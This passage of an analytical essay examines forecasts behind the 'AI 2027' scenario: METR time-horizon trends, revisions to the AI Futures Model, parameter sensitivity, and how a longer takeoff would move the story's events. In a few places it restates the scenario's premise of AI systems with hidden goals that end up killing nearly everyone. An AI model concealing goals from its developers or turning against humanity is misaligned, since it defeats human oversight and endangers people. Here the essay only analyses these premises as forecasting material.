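| Spring 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
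| Spring 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.1 hours | 46 minutes |
| Spring 2027 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| Spring 2028 | 4 months | 27 hours |
| Spring 2029 | 800 years | 5 weeks |
| Late 2029 | infinite | 4 months |

The two curves never differ by more than about 15 per cent over the six years before the forecast, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, but they differ by a factor of 25 three years after it. A writer who trusted the first curve could plausibly have AI take over all coding in 2028. On the second curve, AI would still fail too many projects that take a person a week for that to happen then.

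Even the results of September 2026 do little to decide between the exponential and superexponential curves. For that date, the superexponential curve gives an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and the exponential curve gives about 1.6. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 8 hours, as its reported working week suggests, both curves rise too slowly. The superexponential curve is closer, but an exponential curve that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 8 hours by then.

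To show how little the data rule out, titotal drew six possible futures, none of which he endorsed. If METR's long-run trend continues, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. If the faster growth since 2024 continues, the dates are mid-2027 and mid-2029. In another of the six, the horizon levels off at 10 hours and never reaches either threshold. The fastest curve, on which each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, put both dates in mid-2026. That forecast has already proved wrong, but in 2025 the only evidence against it was its poor fit to the oldest systems.

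### Why the medians moved

The forecasters' own revisions are better evidence than a critic's reruns because they show which changes the forecasters accepted. With Lifland's parameters, the median date for a superhuman coder moved as follows.

| Version | Median | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | August 2027 | |
| Updated model, May 2025 | February 2029 | Diminishing returns to research |
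| Corrected model, late 2025 | November 2029 | Repaired formula for AI's help with research |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 2032 | New treatment of automation, compute and staff |

The first two revisions added 27 months, none of them from new measurements of AI. Nine of those months came from correcting the error in the formula for AI's help.

Lifland estimated how much each change contributed to the other 18 months by making one change at a time and running 5,000 simulations for each. Accounting properly for diminishing returns added 13 months. The forecasters later wrote that they hadn't realised their original model left diminishing returns out. Changed judgements about when superexponential growth begins added five months, and greater uncertainty about software's share of progress added three. The estimates are accurate only to a month or two and don't add up exactly.

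The most likely year moved much less than the median. The May update moved it from 2026 to 2027 in the time-horizon model. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the median slipped 15 months, to March 2030, but 2027 remained about as likely as any other year. The authors could therefore accept an 18-month correction and still say that their story was set in one of the most likely years. However, all the corrections together nearly halved the time-horizon model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

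Some errors barely change the forecast dates. Lifland later found a mistake in his reasoning about how long it would take to make a superhuman coder cheap and fast enough. He had estimated 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 pace, but the correct reasoning would have given about 8 or 22 months, depending on the data. Even using 22 months would delay the milestone by only about four months, because AI is already speeding up research several times over by that stage of the model. An equally large error at the start, before AI helps much, would delay it by more than a year.

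For the December 2025 model, AI Futures Project compared runs with every parameter at its central value. The new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, which is 3.25 years later than the old one with exponential growth and 5 years later than the old one with superexponential growth. (This comparison starts from the April 2025 model, so it partly overlaps with the 27 months.) The project divided the five-year difference roughly like this:

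| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| Measured 80% horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years |
| Other revised parameters, mostly for the horizon trend | 0.4 years |
| AI helps less with research before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | 1 year |

New data about AI therefore explain only about an eighth of the change. Part of the two years attributed to AI's weaker help comes from including diminishing returns. The rest comes from a lower estimate of how much AI helps along the way, about half of which is due to correcting the formula error and half to choosing a more pessimistic curve. The last two rows mainly reflect decisions about what a model should contain, which the forecasters could have made in April 2025 with the information they had.

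In April 2026 the project reversed direction and shortened its timelines for the automated coder, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and to mid-2030 for Lifland, whose median had been mid-2032 four months before. New data probably mattered more this time. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends continued or accelerated, and by April METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the previous leader's.

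Lifland's own median for coding automation has gone from 2030 to mid-2032 and back to mid-2030 in a year. His forecast is still effectively later than it was at the start, because the original 2030 date was for the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone.

### The most influential parameters

The public version of the AI Futures Model has sliders for the five parameters that affect its results most. The parameter with the largest effect on timelines sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa reports in his note for METR that changing it could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

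A simplified calculation shows why. It starts with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, the figure for GPT-5, and assumes the first doubling takes 5.5 months, close to the forecasters' December 2025 estimate. Each later doubling takes $d$ times as long as the one before. The calculation leaves out AI's help with research and any slowdown in compute. The table gives the dates when the horizon reaches one month of work and 130 years, which is roughly the model's central estimate of what an automated coder needs.

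| $d$ | One month of work | 130 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | spring 2028 | summer 2029 |
| 0.92 | summer 2028 | early 2030 |
| 1.00 | summer 2029 | spring 2034 |
| 1.05 | spring 2030 | autumn 2039 |

Varying $d$ across its whole range moves the date by two years with the low threshold and by ten with the high one. Small differences in $d$ compound over 19 doublings, and nobody has observed more than the first few. The two parameters also have to be judged together. Kokotajlo has doubts about both and noted that anyone who switches to exponential growth may need to reinterpret what a time horizon means, and therefore reconsider which threshold to use.

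When Kokotajlo switched to exponential growth and kept his other parameters fixed, the automated coder arrived in 2034, five years later than before. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 moved the date to 2030. Another user who made the growth exponential on the public website got 2042. An exponential scenario can therefore give an early or late date, depending on which part of METR's chart a forecaster extends, much as Kahn's imaginary country grew at 2 or 6 per cent.

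Takeoff speed depends most on how quickly AI improves at research taste and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The new model's median takeoff is slower than the 2025 model's, but AI Futures Project found a 38 per cent chance that takeoff would be at least as fast as the 2025 median. Runs that reach a superhuman coder early also tend to be faster. Doublings accelerated at least as strongly as in the 2025 model in 17 per cent of all runs, but in 35 per cent of runs with a superhuman coder in 2027. A writer who starts with an early date can therefore reasonably give the story a faster takeoff than the model's overall median.

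Kwa's own model has a much narrower range of dates. He varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others at random. The two parameters that delayed 99 per cent automation most were how quickly software improvements get harder and how much extra capability AI needs to automate more of the work. Even when the first is 0.9, near the top of his range, the median is only 2034. The second delays the median to 2036 only if AI needs about 37 times as much effective compute to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 73 per cent. Changing the relative importance of researchers and compute made little difference, because both are growing quickly.

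This robustness arises partly because Kwa left out superexponential growth and the time horizon itself, which together account for most of the range in the AI Futures Model. He had a good reason, since he thought the horizon too poorly defined to settle the parameter. But the omission means his model can't resolve disagreements about superexponential growth.

### Turning a pace into a date

The authors also compare the pace of real AI progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. If AI is advancing at 75 per cent of the story's speed, everything takes $1/0.75$, or 1.33, times as long. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after the story's publication. At the slower pace it takes about 31 months and arrives around November 2027. Superintelligence moves from December 2027 to about November 2028, and the takeoff between the two milestones lengthens from nine months to twelve.

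In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he still intuitively expected the same sequence of events, "just maybe taking a year or two longer". Reaching superintelligence one year later would mean events moving at 73 per cent of the original pace, and two years later would mean 57 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the slower pace continues. If progress instead runs at 75 per cent for one year and then at the story's full speed, the world covers nine months of the story in the first twelve, and every later event comes three months late. The superhuman coder then arrives in June 2027 rather than November, although the first year's pace is the same in both cases.

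The judged pace also depends on what the grader measures. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, against a forecast of 3.4-fold, which is 113 per cent of the forecast pace when comparing exponential growth rates. From publication to GPT-5, the 80% horizon doubled every 5.3 months instead of the model's central 4.5, or 85 per cent of the forecast pace. The 3.6-month doubling time reported for late 2026 would be 125 per cent, though it comes from different tasks. To combine these into one figure, the grader has to choose weights, and for a story about automated research, measures of research should probably count for more than measures of money or chips.

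Stretching the calendar also keeps the events in the same order. It can show when they would happen if AI progressed more slowly, but not whether they would still happen that way, because elections, harvests and factory construction wouldn't slow down with AI.

### Which events depend on which numbers

The last column of this table shows what happens to the main events of *AI 2027* if takeoff still begins in March 2027 but lasts twice as long, assuming the intervals after superintelligence stay the same.

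| Event in the story | Numbers it depends on | With takeoff twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| China steals an AI system, February 2027 | Arrival date; China's share of compute | Same date, with longer to use the stolen system |
| OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, March 2027 | OpenBrain's compute; size of the system | No change |
| Committee chooses to race or slow down, October 2027 | Speed of research; lead over China | May 2028 |
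| Superintelligence, December 2027 | Speed of research; work remaining | September 2028 |
| A million robots a month, end of 2028 | Date of superintelligence; speed of factory conversion | Autumn 2029 |
| AI kills nearly everyone, summer 2030 | AI's goals; growth of the robot economy | Spring 2031 |

The plot depends very little on the number of copies, though it is one of the most striking figures in the story. In Kwa's model the exponent on labour is about 0.2, so half as many copies would lower research output by only 13 per cent, and a tenth as many by 37 per cent. With 20,000 fast AI researchers instead of 200,000, people at OpenBrain still could not read everything they wrote. The number would matter more if copies could replace chips in research, but then the takeoff would be faster than Kwa's equations allow.

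The distribution of compute matters more. OpenBrain has about 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and China as a whole has 12 per cent. If OpenBrain had only 10 per cent, a Chinese project that gathered most of its country's chips could match it, and the committee would have no lead to use for safety work. If several American companies had similar shares, one company's decision to slow down would not stop the others. In his December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo said he did not expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain does.

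### A takeoff twice as long

The longer takeoff in the table comes from halving every AI R&D progress multiplier. The starting multipliers become 2.5, 12.5 and 125 instead of 5, 25 and 250, and the final value becomes 1,000. Research then goes half as fast at every stage, so under the takeoff formula each gap between milestones takes twice as long. The forecasters' central estimate rises from ten months to almost 21, and the takeoff in the story goes from nine months to 18.

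Halving the multipliers is a modest change compared with the drop in these forecasts' multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher, from 417 to 25. Halving them would also slow research before the takeoff begins, but by much less. If Lifland's multiplier for a superhuman coder were 4.25 instead of 8.5, his corrected formula would put that milestone three to seven months later.

The plot is most sensitive at the committee's choice. In the published story, a slowdown can last two or three months before China catches up. Whether it can last longer in the new version depends on what causes the lead. If China is behind by a certain amount of research, and its research slows as much as OpenBrain's, it needs twice as long to catch up, so the slowdown can last four to six months. But if China is behind by the time it takes to steal a system and get it running, the lead is still two or three months.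 In that case, China is closer in capability than in the published story, and slowing down is riskier.

Even a six-month pause would not automatically make AI safer. If AI systems do most of the safety research, working half as fast for twice as long gets the same amount done. The pause helps by giving people more time for work they do at their own speed, such as checking results, arguing about them, negotiating with China or passing a law. The slowdown ending would be more believable if it included more of that work, and there would be less reason to call the company lucky.

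The political setting also changes, because superintelligence now arrives in September 2028, about two months before a US presidential election, and the committee meets during the campaign. The candidates would have had more than a year to learn that AI was doing most of OpenBrain's coding. A small committee could still make the decision in secret, but the plot would need to show how the secret had lasted.

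The published scenario allows a year between superintelligence and the production of a million robots a month, but the new one leaves only three months between superintelligence and the end of 2028. That is too short even to convert a car plant, so the date for reaching a million robots a month has to move later, even if everything else about robot production goes as the authors imagined.

The theft still happens, because it comes before the takeoff and China still has fewer chips. The AI systems also still have hidden goals, because those don't depend on any growth rate or multiplier. A longer takeoff gives researchers more chances to discover the goals but doesn't improve them. If the researchers fail, the story can still end with the AI killing nearly everyone, but nine months later than in the original scenario.

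A three-year takeoff would change much more. The committee would choose in July 2029, under a president who took office that January, and superintelligence would arrive in March 2030. Lifland forecasts a 40 per cent chance of a takeoff longer than three years, so in many plausible futures no single administration would handle the whole crisis.

Moving the start of the takeoff would have a less certain effect. In the model, later takeoffs tend to be slower, so a story that began in 2032 would leave more time for a slowdown. Kokotajlo was not sure this was right, because he thought companies might by then have accumulated so many chips that takeoff would be extremely fast once AI could use them well. A writer who moved *AI 2027* to 2032 would have to choose between these views to decide whether the committee had months or years.
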